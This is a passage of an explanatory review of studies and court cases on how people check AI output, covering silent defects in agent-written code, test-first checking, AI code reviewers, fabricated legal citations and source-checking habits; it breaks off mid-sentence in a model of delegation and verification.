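Dissanayake and colleagues reconstructed what participants did in each of the 71 tasks from their messages to the agent, the tests they ran and, when needed, video from smart glasses.

| Stage reached | Tasks | Where the others stopped |
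|---|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the supplied tests | 65 | 6 relied on the supplied tests |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 made only general checks |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 checked a different risk |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 didn't manage to fix it |

Participants fixed two more defects outside this path, bringing the total to 28. The largest group of failures, 23 of the 43, came from general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Few came from not checking at all.

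One participant noticed that the supplied example for a tagging task never mixed capital and small letters, although the program was supposed to treat them alike. They tried mixed-case input, and the program failed. Finding the error required only comparing the list of requirements with what the example covered.

The five cases of misread evidence show why running a good test isn't enough. Someone who enters a charge and an equal refund and sees 100 can recognize the error only if she knows the answer should be 0. Writing down the expected result before running the program might help, though the researchers didn't test this.

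The kind of defect also made a large difference.

| Task | Silent defect | Input that reveals it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Merges classes that are back to back | One class ends exactly when the next begins | 8% |
| Attendance | Drops people from their second class | One member attends two classes | 25% |
| Equipment | Keeps the first status reading, not the latest | A newer reading appears after an older one | 33% |
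| Waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | An earlier request appears later in the list | 45% |
| Tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" when sorting | The same tag in capital and small letters | 50% |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 75% |

The overall figure of 39% could easily have been much higher or lower with other defects. All six inputs that reveal the defects contain two related items, such as two readings from one machine, so a test with a single ordinary charge or class would always pass. The timetable defect was one wrong symbol, "less than or equal to" where the code needed "less than", and only one of 12 participants fixed it.

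### Time, confidence and skill

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect. Time spent is also a weak indicator of which defects are hard to find. The billing task had the shortest average time, 6.1 minutes, and the highest success rate.

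Participants may have spent some of that time reading and thinking. They went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they didn't. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, found something similar with code completion, where an AI suggests the next lines as a student types. Their tool, Clover, occasionally interrupted students with attention checks, which asked about their current work. Students who accepted more suggestions with the tab key did worse on these checks, and those who spent longer on suggestions did better. The checks didn't measure whether students caught errors, though, and attentive students may simply work more slowly.

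Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning of missed defects. They failed to resolve 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with their own usual ratings. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. It may therefore be better to ask oneself "Did I check this as carefully as I normally do?" than "Am I sure?"

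Beginners in Python resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, but the trend was statistically reliable. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Practice at delegating to AI evidently doesn't replace the ability to read code. This is a concern if, as one interviewee said, programming skills get "rusty" when AI writes everything.

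### What changed in the second round

Participants completed three tasks, saw how their programs had done, then completed three more. They resolved 27.8% of silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks (about 92% did so in the first round and 91% in the second), but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. More of their checks also addressed a specific risk, although that increase could be due to chance.

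Every participant saw their results, so the researchers can't separate the effect of this feedback from the effects of practice or suspicion. One participant, who had thought all three of their programs were right, began to suspect a trap after learning that one was wrong.

Visible failures had a weaker effect. Participants resolved about 40% of silent defects whether these came before or after a task in which the tests had failed. But the timing may have mattered. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they did one task with correct code in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the result is at most a hint that a single success can reduce people's caution after a failure.

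### Agreeing on tests before seeing the code

Programmers can also decide what the code should do before they read it. In test-first checking, they work out the correct results for a few inputs, and the computer discards any program that gives different ones. This is a small form of independent re-derivation, because the programmer works out only those results rather than the whole program.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) built TiCoder, a tool that worked this way, and tested it in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*. They gave 15 programmers three short tasks, with five suggested programs for each, and asked which program, if any, was correct. An older model, GPT-3.5, had written the four wrong suggestions. Each programmer used a different version of the assistant for each task.

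| What the assistant did | Right choices | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| First asked whether two AI-written tests were right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| First asked for the correct results of two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Both versions with tests reliably lowered the mental load people reported, but only the version in which people judged whether the tests were right reliably improved their choices. The differences in time could be due to chance, and they don't suggest that judging tests slowed people down.

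Part of the benefit came automatically, because the tool removed one or two wrong programs once a programmer had judged the tests correctly, leaving fewer to examine. The researchers had also chosen tests that they knew would expose at least one wrong program. In ordinary use, an assistant has to find such tests itself. TiCoder did this by running each test on all the suggested programs and ranking highest the tests that split them most evenly. If three programs give one result and two give another, at least two must be wrong, and the user's answer determines which to discard.

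The programmers who had to supply a test's expected result sometimes got it wrong. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with 0 filled in accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. The tool then discarded the correct program because its output didn't match their answer. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that some people would also have accepted a test with 3 filled in.

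*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that supports that suspicion. In it, 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements about a result that the computer checks when the program runs. Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases. These rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.6.

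The paper gives the example of a program that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. An AI-written assertion for it skipped all pairs with equal values, when it should have skipped only comparisons of an item with itself. If the only close pair in the list is two 5s, the correct answer is yes, but the assertion rejects that answer. The assertion also checks nothing when the program's answer is no.

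Plain-English explanations didn't help overall. People were less accurate with inaccurate or incomplete explanations than with exact ones, and more confident than with no explanation. In think-aloud sessions, programmers often compared each part of an assertion with the program's written description, which can make a wrong assertion look right if it mentions the same things as the description. A concrete case such as "5 and 5 should give yes" might be easier to judge, as it was for many of TiCoder's users, but the two experiments used different people and tasks.

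### When an AI writes the tests

Coding agents can write tests as well as programs, which saves time, but the tests may repeat the program's mistakes. If an agent mishandles refunds, it may write a test that expects a charge of 100 and a refund of 100 to give 100 instead of 0. The program passes, and the test makes the mistake look like a requirement. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants asked the agent to generate tests or handle "edge cases", meaning unusual inputs, without working out which risks the tests covered.

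*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites research in which AI-written tests were less accurate and found fewer bugs when the prompt contained incorrect code. It should therefore be safer to have the AI write tests from the requirements before any code exists, and to have a person check the tests' expected results.

Ferris and Bonilla describe a healthcare business platform whose operator had no formal training in software and relied on AI agents to write it. She couldn't review the code line by line, so she checked that the tests could catch bugs. After fixing a bug, she had it put back to make sure that the corresponding test failed. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said. In the billing example, this would mean making the program ignore refunds again and checking that the refund test fails.

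Some of the platform's other checks failed silently. Monitors confirmed that steps in a backup had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without triggering a warning, and a report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. If 90 of 100 checks pass and the other 10 never run, a report like that shows 100%. This is one case, with no comparison to a platform built another way, so it doesn't show that the operator's methods reduced defects.

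### AI reviewers and written rules

Companies also use AI to review code, often code written by another AI. A reviewer given only the code has to guess what the program was meant to do. In three small experiments, Zietsman (2026) compared such AI reviewers with executable specifications, which are rules that a computer can run as tests. Every experiment used five short programs, each with one planted bug.

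The first set had textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years. Anthropic's Claude found all five in every one of five attempts, and so did the specifications. The second set broke conventions from fields such as insurance and finance. Claude found three of these bugs in every attempt, found one in four of the five attempts, and never found the last. The program with the missed bug used a straight line to estimate interest rates between two dates, instead of the market's conventional formula. Nothing in the program looked wrong, because the code was tidy and the arithmetic was correct.

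The third experiment used four AI reviewers and more obscure conventions. The table shows how many times each reviewer found the bug in five attempts.

| Rule the program broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When a gas-trading day begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
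| The check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| How to bill for electricity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A second company's AI helped with the fuel rule, which only Gemini got right. The program had swapped the reserves, giving jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30. All five of Claude's answers gave the swapped figures as correct. If Claude had also written the tests, they would probably have required the same error. No combination of these reviewers would have found the medical coding bug.

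The specifications caught every bug in all three experiments, but Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were. A real team would have to think of the rules without that knowledge. Every program contained a bug, so the experiments didn't measure how often the reviewers would have objected to correct code. Newer models may apply more of these conventions, but they can't apply a company's private rules unless somebody supplies them.

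The first version of Zietsman's second experiment came closest, by accident, to comparing the same reviewer with and without a specification. The programs' own descriptions included the conventions, so Claude could compare the code with the stated rule. Zietsman replaced the descriptions because they were acting as specifications. The practical lesson for someone using an AI reviewer is to supply the rule, for example "refunds reduce the total", along with the code.

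### How professionals check an agent's work

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers working with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. One of the 13 wrote all his own code. Nine, all working in fields they knew, read the changes the agent had made. The other three, working in unfamiliar fields, didn't necessarily read the code but watched what the agent decided and how the program behaved, for example by clicking through its screens.

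Most of the 13 developers had the AI agent do only a few steps at a time. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once, and the typical developer asked for about two steps per prompt. Small changes are easier to test because there are fewer places where a mistake could be. Five developers also tested more systematically when they used agents, and one had the agent write tests for every change.

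These developers knew that researchers were watching. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) suggests that developers take more shortcuts in their usual work. It draws on interviews in summer 2025 with 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, the interviewers' own company. The developers set limits for agents, planned the work with them and reviewed it afterwards, but rarely watched the agents work.

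When reviewing, many people treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. Some judged the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, and others skimmed the changes for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent because they had little choice. One person released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues would ask exactly how it worked.

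People who rely on tests instead of reading the code can miss Dissanayake and colleagues' silent defects, but this shortcut can still be sensible if the tests are good. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees argued that nobody would need to read the code at all if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they captured everything the product should do. People would then need to think of cases like the refund instead of reading code.

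AI may also change when programmers check their code. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), people programming without AI checked often and briefly throughout their work. With AI, they finished the earlier stages sooner and had more time to check afterwards. Of 16 who had the AI write the code, 11 spent that time reading it to see whether it was good and followed their intended approach. Developers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) similarly described moving from writing code to supervising it.

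None of these studies counted the errors people missed, so they can't show which routine works best. The amount of code has also grown. Ferris and Bonilla cite a developer whose weekly output rose from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 with agents. Reading even 10,000 lines would take a full 40-hour week at 250 lines an hour.

### People who build software without reading it

"Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI and accepting what it writes with little review. For *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) collected 101 blog posts, articles and other sources about vibe coding and found 132 passages on how people checked the results.

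| What the passage described | Share |
|---|---|
| Skipping tests and review | 36% |
| Testing or editing by hand | 29% |
| Trusting the code without checking | 18% |
| Leaving the checks to the AI | 10% |
| Other, such as pasting errors back into the chat | 7% |

These are shares of passages, not of people. One article could supply several passages, and some passages described what other people did. The researchers also left out accounts of experienced developers who reviewed everything carefully, since that isn't vibe coding. The table therefore shows that skipping tests is a common theme in writing about vibe coding, but not how many informal users skip them.

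A program can run and still be faulty, as the billing program is, yet some people in these accounts took a program's running as a sign that it was good. Someone building a small app for her own use may reasonably accept that risk, but someone sending bills to customers needs to test the program on at least a few inputs whose results she has worked out herself.

### The effort of checking code

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people three Python tasks, with and without AI help. According to *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of their paper, people with AI finished faster, wrote more correct programs and reported a lower workload. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and part of that rise was linked to what the researchers call verification load. They calculated this from failed runs, pauses, rewritten code, switches between windows and the time before the program first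 ran. These can also be signs of general difficulty, so the link doesn't prove that checking caused the fatigue.

In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help increased programmers' workload when the task was to understand existing code. The increase occurred with both short and long programs, and familiarity with the programming language didn't reduce it. The proposed explanation is that programmers still had to understand the code themselves, and also had to compare the AI's explanation with their own. When the task is to write a program, the AI at least does the writing.

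The form of the check may matter too. TiCoder's users reported a lower mental load when they judged two short tests before choosing a program than when they went straight to choosing from all five programs. A person can decide in a few seconds whether a charge and an equal refund should come to 0, and once someone writes that as a test, the computer can rerun it after every change the agent makes.

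## Does checking sources catch false citations and claims?

Readers can't test a legal argument by running it, as programmers can with code, but they can open its sources and compare them with what the AI wrote. How many errors they catch depends on what they look for, because a citation can fail in four ways.

| Question | How to check | Example of an error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up somewhere other than the AI's answer | A court case that never happened |
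| Does it say this? | Read the relevant passage | A real case with an invented quotation |
| Is it still valid? | Look for later rulings, corrections or retractions | An accurately quoted case that a higher court has since overruled |
| Is it the right source for this claim? | Ask who produced it and what it covers | A valid California ruling cited on a point of Texas law |

Each check can find errors that the previous one missed. A lawyer who looked up *Roe v. Wade* (1973) would find that the case exists and that the US Supreme Court's decision recognised a constitutional right to abortion. She would need the third check to learn that the court overruled the decision in 2022. Lawyers usually make that check with a citator, a service that lists later rulings on a case and flags those that reject it.

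The name of an invented case can turn up in a genuine legal database because judges repeat it in the rulings that condemn it. A lawyer who searches for the name and sees a result still has to open it to check that the case exists. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how the databases represent these invented cases.

Much of the evidence on source checking comes from court cases, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for mistakes in filings and judges often explain in writing what went wrong.

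### What the court records count

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

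The database includes only errors that the person filing the document missed and someone else noticed. If a lawyer finds an invented case in her draft and deletes it, there is no record of it. The same is true if nobody ever notices it. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the count doesn't give an error rate or a detection rate.

The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. The recent figures may still rise, because older decisions are probably still being added. The total stood at 2,184 on 10 October, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026), and grew by 150 over about the next six weeks. Only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were probably older decisions. A fall in invented cases also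 doesn't mean that AI is misdescribing real cases less often, and those errors are harder for a judge or opponent to notice.

Most of the people caught were not lawyers. Of the 1,492 US entries Vaquill counted in October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The pattern was similar among the 100 confirmed or suspected UK incidents in Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, where 64% involved people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves, 18% involved lawyers acting for others, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more mistakes, since that also depends on how many filings each group produces.

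### Which checks the lawyers skipped

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), an insurance dispute in a California federal court, a lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to write an outline for a ten-page brief. He sent it to K&L Gates, which also represented the plaintiff, without saying that he had used AI. Lawyers there put the research into the brief and didn't ask where it came from. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

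Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling this part of the dispute, looked up the cited cases because they interested him. He couldn't confirm two of them and emailed the lawyers. Later that day, K&L Gates sent a new version without those two citations, but about half a dozen AI errors remained. Wilner concluded that about nine of the original 27 citations were wrong in some way and that at least two of the cases didn't exist.

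Checking only whether each case existed might have caught as few as two of the nine errors. Someone would have had to read the cases to find the others. For example, the brief attributed a long quotation to *National Steel Products*, a real 1985 decision, but Wilner couldn't find those words when he read it. Once the lawyers knew that two citations were bad, they had good reason to check the other 25, but they removed only those two. Wilner threw out the plaintiff's briefs on the issue, refused the order she had sought, and told the firms to pay $31,100.

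In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), Lori Will, a judge in Delaware's Court of Chancery, describes another failed correction. A lawyer in a dispute over legal fees had used AI to revise a brief. Five days after he filed it, the opposing lawyers pointed out invented citations and quotations. The corrected version he filed the next day removed the quotation marks from false statements about the law but kept the statements.

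For instance, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti* for the principle that people in positions of trust almost always share the financial interests of the organisations they serve. *Perconti* is a real case, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. Removing the quotation marks arguably made such errors harder to catch, because a reader can search a decision for an exact quotation in seconds but has to read and understand the decision to reject a paraphrase.

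According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He had assigned the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the cases or rechecking the citations himself. In November 2026, Will ordered him to pay $2,500. She did not penalize the firm, which required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics.

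Incomplete corrections are a recurring problem:

- In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted invented cases but left in the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. Vaquill reports that the court called this a coverup.
- Masnick (2026), in *ai hallucinations*, describes lawyers for an anti-pornography group whose corrected brief contained more fake cases.
- In a case reported in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a clerk caught false quotations. The lawyer had Claude fix them and filed the result without reviewing it.

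In each case, the lawyers changed the text without going back to the sources, or asked an AI to do it for them. A lack of suspicion can't explain this, because somebody had already found an error.

Handing work to someone else creates a similar gap, because each person may assume that another has checked it. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists a petition that neither of the lawyers responsible had reviewed before filing or knew contained AI-written material. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware federal case in which one of three lawyers said he had received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that all three had broken professional rules but fined only the other two.

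Checking a legal filing can require sources other than case law. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony in an appeal. A lawyer who looked up every case cited in the appeal could still have missed the error, because finding it meant reading the trial record.

### What courts and bar bodies require

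US courts mostly apply rules that predate generative AI. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. Delaware's Court of Chancery has a similar rule, and Vice Chancellor Will held that a lawyer can't meet this duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

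Some courts have added more specific requirements. UNC Law Library cites a 2026 change to one state's rules requiring filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". That wording covers the first check and at least part of the second. The third and fourth fit better under the older duty, since an overruled case no longer supports an argument and a ruling from the wrong state may never have supported it.

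Judges have also imposed requirements on individual offenders. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* (Will, 2025), a man representing himself cited some cases that didn't support the points he cited them for. The judge, Will, ordered him to certify his use of generative AI, according to American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for everyone but decided against it, according to Vaquill.

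The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) leaves more to lawyers' judgement. It requires managers to set clear policies on AI, but how much lawyers must check depends on the tool and the task. This is sensible because a lawyer who uses AI to shorten her own paragraph has less to check than one who asks it for precedents, but it means lawyers must decide for themselves when they have checked enough.

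Lawyers' honesty after an error comes to light can affect their penalty. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said that lesser penalties might have been appropriate if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they tried to correct the filing. This gives lawyers a reason to admit their mistakes, but these rulings can't show whether the threat of penalties makes them check more carefully.

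Barago (2026) argues in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* that lawyers increasingly need to check the other side's citations too. Opponents caught the errors in *Leiske*, but they won't always do so reliably. Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that a judge removed lawyers after discovering that both sides had used AI.

### How often legal research tools get it wrong

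Companies sell lawyers AI research tools that search a collection of legal documents and write an answer based on what they find. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, should make invented cases less likely, but the AI can still misread a real case or cite one that doesn't support its answer.

In *Hallucination Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues tested leading tools of this kind and found that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it, so an answer could count as one even when every case it cited was real.

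If errors are independent, a lawyer who asks five questions has a 61% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer at the lower rate and an 86% chance at the higher one. Some of the test questions were deliberately tricky, such as those with a false premise, so the rates in everyday work may be lower. The tools have also changed since the tests, and Charlotin's falling numbers are consistent with some improvement.

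Specialist tools still appear in recent court cases. By Vaquill's count, 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name an AI tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of these name a product sold to lawyers. Many more lawyers may use such products, so this doesn't show that the products are riskier than ChatGPT. In *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 case involving the legal research assistant CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies.

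General AI search engines have the same problem. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) describes an audit by Haus Research of 1,826 citations that Perplexity, an AI search engine, attached to facts about technology companies. In 34.7% of cases, the linked page wouldn't open or contained none of the figures cited. The audit may have missed some errors, because a page could contain a matching figure that didn't support the claim, such as one for a different year.

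### Checking five citations out of 30

Reading every source takes time, so people may be tempted to check a few and trust the rest. Suppose a brief has 30 citations and three are false. A lawyer picks five at random and checks them perfectly. The chance that all five are sound is:

27/30 × 26/29 × 25/28 × 24/27 × 23/26 = 0.57

So she has only a 43% chance of finding at least one false citation. Checking more citations helps, but finding all three false ones is much harder than finding one.

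| Citations checked (of 30) | Chance of finding at least one false citation | Chance of finding all three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 72% | 3% |
| 15 | 89% | 11% |
| 20 | 97% | 28% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

What a person does after finding an error matters as much as how many citations she checks first. Suppose she checks five random citations in a brief that has 30, three of them false. If she fixes any errors she finds and stops, she catches 17% of the false citations on average. If she checks the other 25 whenever one of the first five is false, the average rises to 43%, because she finds all three errors 43% of the time and none the rest of the time. This takes about 16 checks on average, but only five for a brief with no errors.

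Spot checks are more likely to find a mistake when there are more of them. In *Lacey*, about nine of the 27 citations were wrong, so thoroughly checking five at random would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one error. If the lawyers had checked only whether the five cases existed, and just two of the 27 didn't, the chance would have been 34%. That check could easily have found nothing and falsely reassured them about the brief.

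Some citations matter more than others. Looking up 30 case names is quick, but reading 30 decisions could take days, so it may be reasonable to confirm that every source exists and then read the passages the argument depends on, instead of checking five sources at random. This would leave some errors in minor citations. Courts can still penalise those errors, and *Lacey* suggests that they may be numerous.

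### How 16 researchers checked their sources

Academics also depend on citations, and many are used to judging sources. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 researchers, from PhD students to postdoctoral researchers, use AI for their own work. At City St George's, University of London, they asked participants to spend 30 minutes on a task they had already planned, such as finding papers or summarising one, while thinking aloud. The participants didn't know the study was about verification until the interview afterwards.

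Participants mostly checked when something in the answer clashed with what they knew, or when a claim was central to their work. One noticed that a summary had merged two items from a list and went back to the original paper to look. The same person also saw that the AI had named the wrong version of GPT-4 but decided it "kind of doesn't matter". Six participants reported inaccuracies like this and accepted them without checking further.

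Six participants put off checking information until they needed it for a paper, thesis or other work. This saves effort on ideas they never use. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that the later check may never happen. Researchers may also forget in the meantime which of their ideas came from the AI.

One successful check could lead people to stop checking. A participant who had previously received inaccurate quotations looked up one of the AI's quotations and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The participant accepted it and didn't check the other three quotations in the session. One genuine quotation is weak evidence that three others are genuine, and joining parts of two sentences can change what an author meant.

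The participants had plenty of ways to check, but many of them failed in practice:

| What they did | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Asked the AI for sources | One person asked three times and received invented references and the same two partly relevant links |
| Opened the links | Some led to missing or unrelated pages |
| Searched the source for the AI's words | The AI had often rephrased the original |
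| Relied on an AI tool's description of a paper | One person rejected a paper because the tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review |

The rejected paper shows that bad checking can cause false alarms as well as misses. Persistence sometimes helped. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then searched for "mind perception" and found the passage. If they had stopped after the first search, they might have concluded that the AI had made the idea up.

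Participants in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues checked whether papers existed, whether they supported the AI's claims, and whether their authors and journals were reputable. The strategies the researchers describe don't include checking for retracted or superseded papers. Some participants trusted sources because their titles or descriptions echoed the question, then opened them and found they were about something else. The researchers call this an "illusion of relevance".

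The study is good evidence of how checks go wrong, but not of how often. The researchers planted no errors, so they couldn't calculate what share of errors participants caught, and they knew that someone had decided not to check only if that person said so. Talking aloud to an observer may also have made people more careful. Many participants used GPT-4o, which is much weaker than current models.

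### Invented references that passed peer review

Experts who review papers before publication don't reliably catch invented references. In January 2026, the AI-detection company GPTZero reported finding about 100 of them in roughly 50 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Several reviewers normally read each NeurIPS paper, so several people missed the problem in each case. GPTZero sells software for finding such errors, so it had an interest in publicising them, but anyone can check whether a listed paper exists. The affected papers were only about 1% of those accepted.

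*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes a much larger audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Many of the papers were preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, so not all of these citations had been reviewed. But the audit also found that journals catch only a fraction of invented references before publication.

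Reviewers concentrate on a paper's methods and conclusions, and few have time to look up 60 references. They may also assume that the authors have read what they cite, much as the lawyers at K&L Gates relied on the outline they received. An audit that looks for nonexistent papers checks only whether each cited paper exists, so its total leaves out real papers that don't support the claims attached to them.

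### Lateral reading

The fourth check is whether a source is the right one for the claim. Readers often can't tell by reading the source more closely, because a website run by an industry lobby may quote real studies and look like a university's. Lateral reading means leaving the page to look up its publisher or claims in other sources.

The term "lateral reading" comes from research by Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew at Stanford, who watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 students judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and were often swayed by features its owner could easily control, such as an official-looking logo or domain name. The fact-checkers glanced at the site, then opened new tabs and searched for information about the organisation behind it. They reached better-supported conclusions much faster.

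When an AI supplies both the claim and the source, opening the source is only a partial check. Suppose ten good studies have tested a supplement, nine found no benefit, and the AI cites only the one that did. That study is real, hasn't been retracted, and supports the AI's claim, so a reader who checks only the AI's link will find nothing wrong. To find the other nine, she has to search for research on the supplement herself, preferably leaving the AI's conclusion out of her search terms.

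Some pages are also written to attract AI systems. The AI Downside describes research by the firm Trellner, which found 215,128 machine-made "best software" pages on three linked websites. Together, these sites had become the third-largest source for Perplexity's product recommendations. A user who clicked on such a link might find the same recommendation the AI had reported. She would have to look into the website itself to learn that the software may not have been tried by anyone.

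Checking a chatbot's claim with a search engine doesn't guarantee an independent source, because search results now include AI-written answers. A British prosecutor cited a nonexistent case in the High Court, and the Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search (quoted in guestposter, 2026, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*). Several websites may also repeat the same AI-written mistake, so matching pages aren't necessarily independent sources. Reading laterally therefore includes tracing a claim back to whoever first made it, such as the court that issued the ruling or the research team that ran the trial.

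Wineburg and McGrew studied websites, not AI answers. They also compared people in different occupations, so the fact-checkers may have done better partly because they knew more about how misleading websites work. Researchers have since taught lateral reading to students, which tests the habit more directly.

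## Is it the habit that matters, or the knowledge behind it?

People who catch many AI mistakes often check more than others and know more about the subject. Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers had both advantages over the students. They may have caught more because they checked, or checked well because they knew what could be wrong.

If an AI writes a leaflet about a children's medicine and gives the adult dose, a careful reader with no training might look up the dose, find the same number on a page about adults and approve the leaflet. A pharmacist might see the mistake immediately because she expects a child's dose to depend on weight, but she'll miss it too if she skips that line.

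The two explanations predict different results in three comparisons:

| Comparison | If checking is what counts | If knowledge is what counts |
|---|---|---|
| One person meets two errors | She catches the one she checks more carefully | She catches the one she knows more about |
| People have equal knowledge, but only half have to check | Those who check catch more | Both halves catch about the same |
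| People have unequal knowledge but do the same check | Everyone catches about the same | Those who know more catch more |

Comparing one person's catches and misses is especially useful because her general skill and her way of rating herself stay the same. Dissanayake and colleagues made this comparison for 16 programmers who caught one silent defect and missed another. The programmers felt they had been more thorough when they caught the defect. This is only weak evidence for the habit, because they rated themselves after each task, and finding a defect may have made them feel thorough. They may also have known more about one task than the other. Someone who has run a booking system will probably think of back-to-back classes without being especially careful. A stronger experiment would randomly assign which of each person's tasks she has to check closely.

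Tao and colleagues randomly chose which students had to justify their decisions, so the groups' knowledge should have been roughly equal. The students who had to justify their decisions accepted far fewer flawed suggestions, so a habit can help even without extra knowledge.

Knowledge also seems to matter when people have the same material in front of them. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, and advanced Python programmers resolved more silent defects than beginners did. A participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study accepted the AI's code after running the tests, having "understood the expected output but not all of the implementation". The less experienced programmers weren't correspondingly less confident, so they had little warning that they lacked the knowledge they needed.

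### A model of who bothers to check

Knowledge may also determine whether people check at all. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, describe this possibility mathematically. The worker in their model chooses what share of her tasks to give to an AI (d, from 0 to 1) and how much effort to spend verifying the results (s). If she finds an error, she does the task again herself. The chance that a task ends up right is:

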